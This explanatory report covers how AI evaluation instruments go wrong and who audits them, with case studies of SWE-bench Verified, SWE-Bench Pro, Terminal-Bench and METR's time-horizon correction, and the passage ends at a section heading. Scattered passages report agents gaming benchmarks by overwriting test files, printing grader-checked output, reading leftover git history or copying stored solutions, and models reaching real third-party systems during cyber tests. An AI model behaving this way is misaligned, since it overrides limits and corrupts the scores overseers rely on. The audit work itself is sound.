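# Who checks the tests: roles for auditing evaluation instruments in AI safety teams

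## What an evaluation instrument is and how it goes wrong

An AI evaluation tests an AI system by giving it an input and applying a rule to the output to decide how well the system did. AI companies evaluate their own models before releasing them. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also evaluate models, as do independent groups such as METR, a non-profit that measures how much AI systems can do without human help. Many current evaluations test agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps by running commands, editing files or clicking through websites. The results appear on leaderboards, in research papers, and in the safety reports, or system cards, that companies publish with a new model.

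An evaluation instrument is everything that turns a model's behaviour into the reported result: the tasks, the environment the model works in, its prompts and tools, the grader (the test script, answer key, human or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded) and the code that combines the verdicts into one number. An instrument error is a fault in any of these parts that makes the reported result differ from what its publisher says it measures. Such errors can make a model look weaker or stronger than it is.

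### From task to published number

Terminal-Bench, a popular set of tasks that agents carry out at a computer's command line, illustrates the parts of an evaluation instrument. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* describes each task as a folder holding an instruction, a Docker environment (in effect a disposable computer) and a test script. Whoever runs the evaluation pairs the model with an agent tool, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, that lets the model keep interacting with the terminal. When the model stops, the test script checks the result. The transcript of the attempt consists of its messages, tool calls and tool outputs.

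The typical error in the task text is an omission, and it makes the model look weaker. For example, a task may ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests check only one location. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that an audit of Terminal-Bench found this problem. In a subtler case, several METR tasks told agents to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored them.

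Environments can also be faulty, usually to the model's disadvantage. One task in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer use, asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data. Tight limits on time and memory can also put models at a disadvantage. When Terminal-Bench's maintainers recalibrated those limits and repaired tasks for version 4.0, agents hit fewer timeouts and errors. Other faults help the model. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history (the log of past file changes) left by earlier attempts. A misconfigured environment can also affect systems outside the test. In 2026, Claude models got into real third-party systems during cyber evaluations that Anthropic found had internet access.

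The prompts and tools around a model are called the scaffold or harness, and a poor one makes the model look weaker, sometimes by a lot. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re kept the same OpenAI model, switched from Codex to a different agent tool, and saw accuracy drop by up to 29.9 percentage points. A bigger budget per task closed the gap, so the agents had been running out of time, not ability. An older forum post, *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, collects cases where this problem affected safety claims. In one, Meta had tested a model for dangerous cyber skills, and other researchers who redid a set of those tests with better tools raised the result from 5% to 100%. The post adds that the model was not dangerous, but that Meta's evidence for saying so was no good. Whether a weak scaffold counts as an instrument error depends on the claim.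 It may be true that a model scored 40% with a particular tool but false that it can do no better.

A grader can be so strict that it rejects good work or so lenient that it accepts bad work. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, the grader marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…". A software benchmark can pass a faulty patch because its tests miss an important edge case. The answer key may also be wrong. Human checkers of *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a benchmark of tool use, found 99% of its questions valid but only 79% of its reference answers fully correct. Partly for that reason, the benchmark grades the effects of an agent's actions instead of its final answer.

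Statistical analysis gets less attention than graders do, though a fault there reaches every score at once. METR reports a "time horizon" for each model, the length of task (in human working time) at which it expects the model to succeed half the time. It fits a curve of the form

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where p is the chance of success, t the task's length, h the 50% time horizon, β the steepness of the curve, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The fit should pick the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Until 3 March 2026 METR's code also subtracted a penalty proportional to β². This flattened every curve a little, and for strong models a flatter curve crossed the 50% line further out. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) says the fix cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, so the error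 had made them look stronger. That was smaller than the uncertainty METR already declared, often a factor of two in both directions, but unlike sampling noise it pushed all the strongest models the same way.

Evaluation scores are also noisy. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and found that a score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. A published gain of two or three points may therefore be luck. Of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed in *Measuring what Matters*, only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

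Finally, whoever writes the report can put the wrong number in the table, which can make the model look better or worse than it is. OpenAI published benchmark results for its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026 and had changed several of them by the next evening. Some went up, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, so anyone who had copied those figures on the first afternoon had recorded lower scores than the revised ones.

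### Task validity and outcome validity

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful terms for sorting these faults. Task validity holds when a task is "solvable if and only if the agent possesses the target capability". Outcome validity holds when a positive verdict from the grader indicates that the agent completed the task.

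Each condition can fail in two ways. A task can contain a shortcut that lets an agent complete it without the capability, so the score comes out too high, or it can be impossible even for an agent with the capability, so the score comes out too low. A grader can also inflate the score by passing unfinished work or deflate it by failing finished work.

Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and added a third part on honest reporting. They drew the items from 17 widely used agent benchmarks, earlier reports of flaws, and their own experience building tests. Under the checklist, developers should clear leftover data before each task, keep the answers where the agent cannot reach them, write an automatic solver to prove that each task can be done, and look into odd results from trial runs, such as agents that fail easy tasks or succeed only on hard ones.

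They then applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting. Eight came with no acknowledgment of weaknesses in their design or implementation. The table lists the newly found flaws whose effects Zhu and colleagues measured.

| Benchmark | What agents do | Flaw | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
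| τ-bench (airline part) | Serve customers | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible requests | A do-nothing agent gets 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Add features to software | Agents can overwrite the test files | An agent can get 100% without solving any task |
| KernelBench | Write code for graphics chips | Test inputs vary in value but never in shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
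| WebArena | Use websites | Text matching ignores irrelevant extra content, and a model acting as judge accepts empty replies on some tasks | 1.4 to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld (Chrome part) | Use a web browser | Websites changed after release and broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one leading agent |

The figures for τ-bench and SWE-Lancer describe what an idle or cheating agent could score. They show how serious the flaws are, and it is embarrassing that the do-nothing agent beat one built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. But they don't show that any honest agent's published score was off by that much. The KernelBench and OSWorld figures are better evidence about real scores because they come from rechecking the work of real agents. Zhu and colleagues chose benchmarks for their popularity, so "seven in ten" describes the ten they chose and shouldn't be read as an estimate for other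 benchmarks.

The distinction between the two kinds of validity is sometimes unclear. Zhu and colleagues use the do-nothing agent as their main example of poor task validity, because it passes without any knowledge of airline tickets. They also list it as a failure of the grader, which checks only that the database has not changed. A developer could fix the problem by changing either the task or the grader.

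They used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws in web applications. For one type of attack, the grader looked for the command SLEEP in the database log, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in its query, even if the command never ran. For another, agents passed suspiciously often in trial runs because they could reach the target server directly from their own network without attacking anything. The repairs reduced the benchmark's overestimation of agent performance by 33 percentage points.

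Both conditions assume that the target capability is the right one to test. Bean and colleagues examine the broader question of construct validity, or how well a score supports claims about what people care about, such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers they reviewed offered any evidence of it. An instrument can be free of bugs and still measure something of little interest, and reading the grader code will not reveal that.

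### How often, and in which direction

Several audits from 2026 give error rates. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two AI models labelled every transcript, and two groups of people independently labelled 104 of them, including every case on which the models disagreed. The recorded failure was wrong in 15.3% of the attempts (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). The grader had rejected valid work in 10.7% of the attempts, and the task was broken in 4.7%. The error rate ranged from 0 of 24 attempts on WorkArena to 21.7% on WebArena and AssistantBench.

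*Benchmark Factory* (2026) describes a method for building coding benchmarks. In it, three engineers rated 58 verdicts and judged five wrong. All five were failing verdicts on tasks whose text omitted details the grader required. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and agents' scores rose by up to 12 points after the repairs.

These findings are only limited evidence that instruments mostly underrate models, because auditors tend to look where something seems off, and a capable model failing an easy task seems off in a way that a pass does not. Dong and colleagues checked no passes. *Benchmark Factory* did check them and found none wrong, but in a sample of 30 tasks. Zhu and colleagues looked for shortcuts and found plenty of overrating.

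Errors in a benchmark distort models' scores much more than their rankings. The Terminal-Bench repairs barely changed the order of 19 agents (the rank correlation between before and after was 0.958). Dropping 104 tasks with inconsistent reference solutions from the 750 in *DynamicMCPBench* raised every model's score by about six points and left the order unchanged. Errors like these are tolerable when choosing the best model from a leaderboard, but not when deciding whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold.

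### A worked example

In this invented example, a company has a test of 100 tasks for a dangerous skill, and its policy calls for extra safeguards once a model scores 65%. The grader rejects correct solutions in 20 of the tasks, so no model can pass them. In another 10, it accepts incomplete solutions, so any attempt passes. The remaining 70 tasks are sound. The model being tested correctly solves 70% of the tasks in each group.

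The model scores 0.7 × 70 = 49 on the sound tasks, 0 on the strict ones and 10 on the lenient ones. Its total is 49 + 0 + 10 = 59%, so it falls below a threshold it should have cleared by five points.

A model that truly solves a share p of the tasks gets a reported score of 0.7p + 0.10 on this test. A model has to solve nearly 79% of the tasks to score 65%, while one that solves 20% scores 24%. The test therefore overstates the performance of models that solve less than a third of the tasks and understates the performance of those that solve more. The order of the models never changes, so the error would not show on a leaderboard.

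Fixing only some of a test's errors can make its score less accurate. The strict tasks lower the model's score by 14 points and the lenient ones raise it by 3. Fixing only the lenient tasks moves the score from 59% to 56%, further from the true value. Fixing only the strict ones gives 73%, which is too high but on the right side of the line. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, models evaluation as a series of stages that each lose some valid signal, so that losses of 30%, 20% and 25% leave at most 42%. Caban offers this as a rough bound, not a theorem. Scores don't have to follow that pattern, since errors in opposite directions can cancel and leave a score that is right by accident.

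### Why safety decisions depend on it

Companies act on such scores. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that benchmarks and expert-led tests together led the company to place Astra at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, its first model at that level. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards. It also doubted Astra's 100% score on a public exploit benchmark because the model might have been exposed to the material before, so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed vulnerabilities. Anthropic says its testing informed the decision to deploy Claude Opus 4.5 under its AI Safety Level 3 Standard, a set of security and misuse precautions. It later released a stronger model in two forms, one only for a small number of trusted partners, and cited the model's capabilities as the reason.

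A survey is also an evaluation instrument, and both its questions and its tally can be wrong. Anthropic's models had outgrown most of its tests of autonomous research by February 2026, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the company based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

Which direction of error is dangerous depends on what the test measures. In a test for a dangerous skill, the dangerous error makes the model look weaker than it is, because the company may then never add the safeguards it needs. In a test for good behaviour, such as whether a model respects a restriction, the dangerous error is a grader missing violations. Errors in the other direction cost money and cause delays, so a company has a strong incentive to look for them.

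### Noticing, diagnosing, correcting, telling

Dealing with an instrument error takes four steps: noticing that a result looks wrong, tracing the cause to a stage of the instrument, correcting the result, and telling the people who relied on the old one.

CORE-Bench went through all four in late 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents run from Princeton University. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, noticed that the model did far better with Claude Code as its scaffold, and better still after some grading errors were fixed. The leaderboard's team spent three days validating this, then announced it in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* and put a notice on the leaderboard's results page, *CORE-Bench Hard*. The corrected score was 95%. Diagnosis matters here because the 53-point increase had two causes,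 a better scaffold and corrected grading, and only the grading errors were plainly faults in the benchmark.

Noticing a problem with an evaluation may require only a look at the results. Anthropic, for example, treats a 0% pass rate over many attempts as a likely sign of a broken task. Diagnosing the problem usually requires the transcripts and the grader's code. Correcting a number requires authority over it, and telling the people who used it requires knowing, or guessing, who they are.

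A team can do the third step and skimp on the fourth. METR listed its modelling correction among its published work in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) and later explained the mistake at length, including the formula. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a dated change log, which records that on 22 September, 19 days after publication, the company revised Astra's scores on a set of health benchmarks because of a "misconfiguration". That is a proper notice, but it omits the old values, so a reader who didn't save them cannot tell whether the original scores were too high or too low. Forlini described the changes to Astra's launch announcement as quiet.

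Several parties could take on some or all of this work. The people who build a test, including the curators who write, select, label or repair its tasks and answers, can check it themselves. A measurement team is a standing group responsible for the quality of evaluations rather than for running any particular one. An internal auditor works for the organisation but outside the team whose evaluation is under review. An outside reviewer is a person or body that the organisation does not employ. A keeper of hidden known answers holds a blind set, which is a set of items whose correct answers (the ground truth) are hidden from the people or systems being checked. The keeper may also plant deliberate mistakes, called seeded errors, to see whether a checker finds them. An AI system can read tasks, grader code and transcripts in bulk and flag what looks wrong.

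## Checks by the people who build the test

Curators can check a test and repair its tasks before anyone relies on the scores. They know what they wanted each task to measure, which a later reader has to guess from the text and code. They also control the official copy, so their repairs reach every user, while a user's own repair reaches fewer people. For example, the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes patching a coding benchmark to keep agents from looking up the answers, and warns that the official copies may remain unpatched.

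The best-documented cases are SWE-bench, its two successors, and Terminal-Bench. Their curators did a great deal of work, but many of the tasks were still faulty.

### The curator's work

A curator normally writes or obtains a reference solution, a worked answer that proves the task can be done. In *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, Bercovich (2026), who has reviewed tasks for Terminal-Bench since August 2025, explains how to check these solutions for signs of inside knowledge. A fair solution first runs the commands an agent would need to discover the problem. If it goes straight to the fix, the author has probably relied on a fact that the instructions leave out. Authors can easily miss this because they already know the answer. For example, someone who plants typos in a set of invoices and then writes a method that catches them could just as easily have planted typos that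 the method misses.

Bercovich next recommends running a capable agent on the task five times and reading the transcripts of the failures to see what they have in common. The curator has to decide whether the agent failed because the task is hard or because it is unfair. The instructions may have left something out, or the tests may have demanded too much. In one case, GPT-5 failed because it kept opening files in an interactive text editor and getting stuck there.

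Curators can also try to cheat on their own tasks. Bercovich automated this for every task that people submit to Terminal-Bench by instructing an agent to hack the task and checking whether it succeeds. An audit that grew out of that work examined five public benchmarks of this type and found that agents could cheat on over 15% of the tasks. Some agents simply printed the output that the grader checked for.

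Several people can label the same task independently, so that one person's mistake isn't enough to keep or remove it. OpenAI did this on a large scale in 2024.

### SWE-bench Verified

Researchers released SWE-bench in 2023. Each task comes from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. The agent gets a project's code and an issue, which is a user's report of a bug or request for a feature. It must write a patch, a change to the code that resolves the issue. The grader then runs tests that the agent never sees. Most of the tests that decide the outcome were included in the human programmer's own fix. They fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. Other tests check that the patch has not broken anything else.

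OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking catastrophic risks, as one measure of how well models can act on their own, but it found that some tasks were nearly impossible. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task in which the agent receives a bug report about a function that ignores one of its settings. The test requires a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the project's programmers chose later, in a discussion the agent cannot see. OpenAI credits Tao Lin with first pointing out many of these problems.

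OpenAI recruited 93 software developers who knew Python to screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Each developer first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled. Three developers then independently labelled each task. They rated from 0 to 3 how badly the issue was underspecified and how far the tests would reject valid solutions, and they could note any other major problem. OpenAI used the worst of the three ratings, so it discarded a task if even one developer gave it a 2 or a 3.

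The developers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. In all, OpenAI filtered out 68.3% of tasks. It then drew 500 from the rest, including as many as possible that would take a developer more than an hour. It released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI acknowledged that the filter was probably too strict, but preferred that to keeping bad tasks.

GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Removing hard tasks could have been enough to raise the score, so OpenAI compared results on tasks of similar estimated difficulty. Scores had risen within those groups too, as one would expect if the discarded tasks were impossible.

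Eighteen months later, OpenAI audited its own work. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or flaws in the benchmark. It picked the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

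OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 82 of those tasks (59.4%) had serious faults. In 49, the tests required the fix to be written in a particular way. For instance, one test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails immediately. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the issue never mentions. One of these tasks comes from a fix for three issues, but the agent sees only one of them. The remaining seven had other faults.

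The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that the engineers reviewed, not to the whole benchmark. OpenAI had selected tasks that a strong model failed, which are more likely to be faulty. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, and the true share could be higher because the engineers did not review the other 362.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the tasks and their solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the issue didn't ask for, and the model recalled in its written reasoning which version of the software had introduced it. The two problems made each other worse, because a model that remembers the original fix is more likely to pass a test that requires an unstated detail.

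On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended using SWE-Bench Pro until a better benchmark was available, on the grounds that Pro showed fewer and milder signs of contamination. OpenAI reported no audit of Pro's tests.

### SWE-Bench Pro and the advice to use it

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built *SWE-Bench Pro* at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public, and favours changes that span several files. The team knew about the faults in earlier benchmarks and designed a process to avoid them. People rewrote each issue, added a list of requirements and, where needed, wrote an interface section with the names that the tests expect. The team ran the tests three times to remove any that passed only sometimes,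 and annotators dropped tests that were too broad or irrelevant. The team described all the tasks as "human-verified".

On 24 February, one day after OpenAI's recommendation, an outside writer published an audit of 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks, done with a language model's help, and urged people not to switch to Pro. The most common fault was that tests were too lenient. In one task, new users of a web forum should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address, so neither checks this. The requirements sections also often described far more of the original fix than an agent needed to pass.

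The writer also found a task whose tests pass only if the code contains a bug. The programmers of the software, flipt, had mistakenly written its "is not one of" operator to behave like "is one of", and they corrected it in a later change. The benchmark's tests come from before the correction, so an agent that implements the operator correctly fails.

Almost four months passed before a major user dropped the benchmark. Artificial Analysis, a firm that publishes comparisons of AI models, included a selection of hard Pro tasks when it launched its Coding Agent Index in May. It removed them in June, according to the version history in its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the firm did so because some models had copied solutions from the projects' stored history of changes. Artificial Analysis replaced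 Pro with DeepSWE, made by Datacurve. Datacurve had publicised the copying in May, as VentureBeat reported.

The replacement raised OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points, moving it past Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. On the Pro tasks alone, Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31.

### OpenAI's July audit

OpenAI retracted its recommendation on 8 July 2026, four and a half months after making it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains how the company had audited all 731 public tasks.

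An automated filter first analyzed each task's instructions, tests and attempts by several models, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then sent these tasks through two separate reviews.

In one review, AI agents built on Codex investigated each task inside its own environment, where they could run the tests and read the surrounding code. This let them distinguish tasks that lacked necessary information from tasks whose gaps a programmer could fill from the project's conventions. After the agents had repeated the investigation several times independently, a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken.

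In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each task after OpenAI trained them on the benchmark's aims and the types of fault. They saw the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution, and had to form their own judgement before seeing the pipeline's analysis or the transcripts. They then assigned a label and a severity, and passed disagreements up for further review. They judged 249 tasks (34.1%) to be broken.

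OpenAI summarised the two results as about 30% and reports that the engineers' judgements overlapped with the agent pipeline's categories in 74% of cases. That figure concerns the kind of fault, so the other 26% are not necessarily disagreements about whether a task was broken. The largest gap was over lenient tests, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the pipeline in 4.1%.

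Having the engineers judge the tasks before reading the analysis was a good precaution, because people who read a confident analysis tend to adopt it. However, this hid only the details of the analysis. The filter had already picked the tasks, so anyone who knew that had reason to expect faults, which would make the 34.1% too high. The engineers also never saw the other 445 tasks, so they couldn't catch any faults the filter missed there, which would make the figure too low.

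The audit also casts doubt on high scores. OpenAI notes that the best result on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that scores 80.3% fails 144 of 731 tasks, fewer than the 200 that OpenAI's researcher judged broken, so it must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or 105 by the engineers' count. Lenient tests would account for some of those passes. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered a detail it had no fair way of knowing, or copied the solution.

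OpenAI named no replacement this time. It called for experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models, because the tests in open-source projects check one particular change, and the programmers who wrote them had no reason to allow for other good solutions.

### The builders' own repair

In October 2026, Scale AI published a corrected version with Reflection AI, another AI company. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) removed 89 of the 731 public tasks and repaired 391. Jeff Da, one of two lead authors on the original paper, is also a lead author on the new one.

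Their last round of checks shows how a curator's repair can work. An AI agent compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution, and a human auditor reviewed what it flagged. Separately, four combinations of model and agent tool attempted every task, and an AI judge decided whether the model or the task caused each failure. Together these checks flagged 200 tasks. Twenty-three engineers then decided which flags were right, citing the relevant lines of code. They spent 404 hours, about two per task, and found that 45 of the tasks had been flagged wrongly.

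The engineers could correct a task's instructions but not loosen its tests, because a looser test would measure something else. If the tests were at fault, the task was usually dropped. After one engineer edited the instructions, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a solution from the new text alone. The edit was kept only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

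In one repaired task, the agent had to list the applications on a Mac. The hidden test expected "Sample", but the instructions led agents to report "Sample.app". None of the agents that Dan and colleagues ran had solved the task before the repair. Once agents were told to leave off ".app", all five systems they tested passed. On the corrected benchmark, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of tasks.

The number of faulty tasks in the public set depends a good deal on who is counting.

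| Who counted | What they counted | Tasks out of 731 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | Broken tasks among the 286 flagged | 200 (27%) |
| OpenAI, five engineers per task | Broken tasks among the same 286 | 249 (34%) |
| Dan and colleagues | All tasks they repaired or removed | 480 (66%) |
| Dan and colleagues | Only unstated requirements, contradictions and insufficient tests | 190 (26%) |

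The 66% includes 223 tasks that needed changes only to their grading files, such as a script that ran a project's whole test suite and sometimes ran out of memory. Without these and a few smaller groups, the builders' count is close to OpenAI's, though the two teams may have picked different tasks.

Another group had already published a repair, *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, which revises 102 tasks that users and outside auditors had reported. Two corrected versions of the benchmark now exist, so a score on "SWE-Bench Pro" means little unless the version is specified.

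### Terminal-Bench 2

Terminal-Bench's curators also learned from their first version. In *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, Merrill and Shaw (2025) say they were not satisfied with how well they had verified version 1.0. Users had found problems with several tasks. One involved downloading a YouTube video, and a solution could work one day and fail the next because YouTube kept changing its bot defences.

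Each of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, released on 7 November 2025, got an average of three hours of human review. The curators also used language models to look for faults and had an agent try to cheat on every task. Several AI companies and data suppliers told them the test environments were among the best they had seen.

One outside writer later audited SWE-Bench Pro with a language model and still found faults. The writer gave Claude Opus 4.5 each task's instructions, files, reference solution and tests, and asked it to rate from 1 to 5 how well the tests covered the task. The model rated 15 tasks at 3 or below. The writer checked them by hand, rejected two of the complaints, and lacked the expertise to judge three more, which left ten tasks with real faults. In one, an agent is supposed to recover lost work from a project's history and merge it back, but it can read finished copies of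 the files in a folder, and the tests check only the files' contents. In another, the reference solution breaks the instructions in a case that no test covers.

On 6 May 2026, the maintainers released version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, with fixes to the 28 tasks that Buchanan and colleagues had found defective (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Nine had depended on outside software or websites that changed after release. Eight did not allow enough time or computing power for at least one valid approach. Others had instructions that didn't match their tests. For example, one task asked for a PostgreSQL database query, but its tests expected the output of Spark SQL, a different system. Many of the fixes began with user reports, and work by the Chinese AI company Z.AI contributed to 11 of them.

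The totals from the two audits can't be compared because the auditors looked for different things. The writer asked whether the tests would accept bad work. The maintainers mostly repaired tasks that good work could not pass, and after their changes at least one agent had solved every task.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since decided to keep revising the benchmark indefinitely. With version 4.0, they adopted a numbering system that shows which old results are still usable. When the first number changes, everyone must run their agents again. When the second changes, they only need to regrade saved work, and a change to the third leaves existing scores valid. Version 4.0 fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, and version 4.1 made more corrections, including to graders that had rejected valid solutions. The maintainers publish their decision on every reported fault.

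### Why the curators missed so much

Some of these faults look careless. In one Pro task, the description calls for a single space but the hidden test expects two. Anyone who compared them carefully could have caught that, and noticing the mismatch between PostgreSQL and Spark SQL did not require an advanced model.

But the hours that the curators spent make it hard to accuse them of not trying. People working carefully still overlook things, and three reviewers per task are fewer than they sound. OpenAI's 2024 screening removed about 1,160 tasks, and its later audit found 82 faulty ones among the 500 it had kept. If every removed task deserved removal, the screening missed 82 of 1,242 faulty tasks, or 6.6%. Three developers who each overlook 40% of faults, independently of one another, will together overlook

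0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%

of them. Ordinary oversight is therefore enough to explain the result. The real miss rate was probably higher, since the filter also removed good tasks and the audit skipped most of the ones that remained.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two AI models compare the task descriptions in SWE-bench Verified with the tests. The models agreed that 117 of the 500 tasks, or 23%, had tests that would reject some reasonable fixes. Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the tests on the flagged tasks and regraded patches that had failed, and 61% of them passed. Loosening a test can also let bad patches through. When they forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither of the first two models had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, less than half the rate for the flagged tasks.

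Adding more reviewers doesn't help with mistakes that all the reviewers share, and SWE-bench's curators shared an assumption. In both Verified and Pro, the tests and the reference solution come from the same human fix. The reference solution will pass those tests however odd they are, so running it proves only that one solution passes and can't reveal an error that the solution and the tests share. The flipt task got through because the project's code and its tests contained the same bug. Deng and colleagues knew that such tests could reject good work, and tried to solve the problem by telling agents more about what the tests required. Dan and colleagues later found 141 tasks where the instructions still left out something that the tests required, and 22 where they gave too much away.

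The curators also assumed that a patch that passes the tests is a good patch. METR (2026) asked software maintainers whether they would accept patches into their projects. Their approval rate was about 24 percentage points below the automated grader's scores, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers accepting only 68% of the original human patches. OpenAI's 2024 screeners were poorly placed to notice this gap because they rated whether the tests were too strict and could report a lenient test only in a free-form comment.

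OpenAI puts more weight on progress in AI, arguing that faults are easier to find now because models can inspect tasks in depth at a scale that used to be impractical. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a case study of CORE-Bench, also links the discovery of faults to rising scores. This makes sense because a broken task looks like any other hard one while agents fail most tasks, but once they solve nearly everything, the few remaining failures stand out. Claude Opus 4.5, which found the gaps in Terminal-Bench 2, did not exist when the curators built the benchmark. Dan and colleagues also report that 39 of their 200 flagged tasks were identified only when strong agents attempted them and the tests rejected reasonable work.

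The other 161, though, came from comparing the instructions with the tests and the reference solution, without running anything. The timing also counts against OpenAI's explanation. The outside writer found Pro's faults within a day of the recommendation, using a model that anyone could pay for. OpenAI had comparable models and was already using GPT-5 to look for contamination in SWE-bench Verified, so it could have audited a sample of Pro before recommending it. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) goes further, arguing that peer-reviewed research had reported problems such as contamination and wrong reference answers for years before OpenAI retired Verified. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail with audit results, the hidden requirements that tests assume, and a second score on a cleaned subset.

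Stronger models explain some of the late discoveries, but a reader could have found most of the faults in Pro in September 2025. The shared assumption about tests probably did the most damage, because it carried the same fault from SWE-bench into Verified and then into Pro, even though people were looking for it. The best remedy that any of these curators tried was the blind rewrite in SWE-Bench Pro V2. An engineer who has never seen the reference solution cannot fill a gap in the instructions from memory, so the gap shows up as a failed test. The method takes a skilled person's time for every edited task, and it works only against strict tests, because a lenient test passes the engineer's solution as well as wrong ones.

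No review before release could have caught the nine Terminal-Bench tasks that broke when outside software or websites changed. Catching such failures requires someone to keep checking the benchmark after release. Terminal-Bench's users waited six months for the corrections in version 2.1, and SWE-Bench Pro's users waited thirteen months for its builders to release a repaired version.

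## Checks by a dedicated measurement team

Some faults appear only when a particular model takes a particular test. The model may refuse the task, ignore the tools it needs, or look up the answer on a website. A curator who reads the task before release cannot foresee all of these faults, and each new model can introduce new ones.

A measurement team is better placed to notice problems with a test because it sees results from many models on many tests. An open internet connection can spoil a coding test and a hacking test in the same way, so a team that finds the problem in one can fix it in both. The team can also reuse its software and employ statisticians whom no single project could afford. Its members did not build the test and are not waiting for the score, so they have less reason to accept a score just because it looks plausible.

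### The Science of Evaluation team

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a well-documented measurement team, called Science of Evaluation. According to AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, the institute's domain teams each study one kind of risk, such as cyber misuse, and build and run their own tests. The cyber team had built more than 80 automated tests. The Science of Evaluation team works across all these domains, as does a group that tries to get the best possible performance out of each model.

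The team aims to be "an independent voice" on the quality and limits of measurements by AISI and other organisations. It stress-tests AISI's claims and methods, builds tools for analysing results, and runs experiments on how reliable common testing practices are. AISI does not list any power to withhold results among the team's methods.

UK AISI's *Science of Evaluations* page lists the team's publications from its first year or so. In May 2025 the team released HiBayES, a statistical method for evaluations with little data. The method assumes that related tasks and models behave somewhat alike, so a few attempts on one task also inform the estimates for similar tasks. That helps when a test is too expensive to repeat many times. In July the team published a framework for assessing language models that act as graders. The framework estimates the grader's reliability in the same analysis that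 answers the researcher's main question. A week later the team published a protocol for elicitation experiments, which measure how much prompts, tools and other adjustments can improve a model's performance.

### What 6,390 transcripts contained

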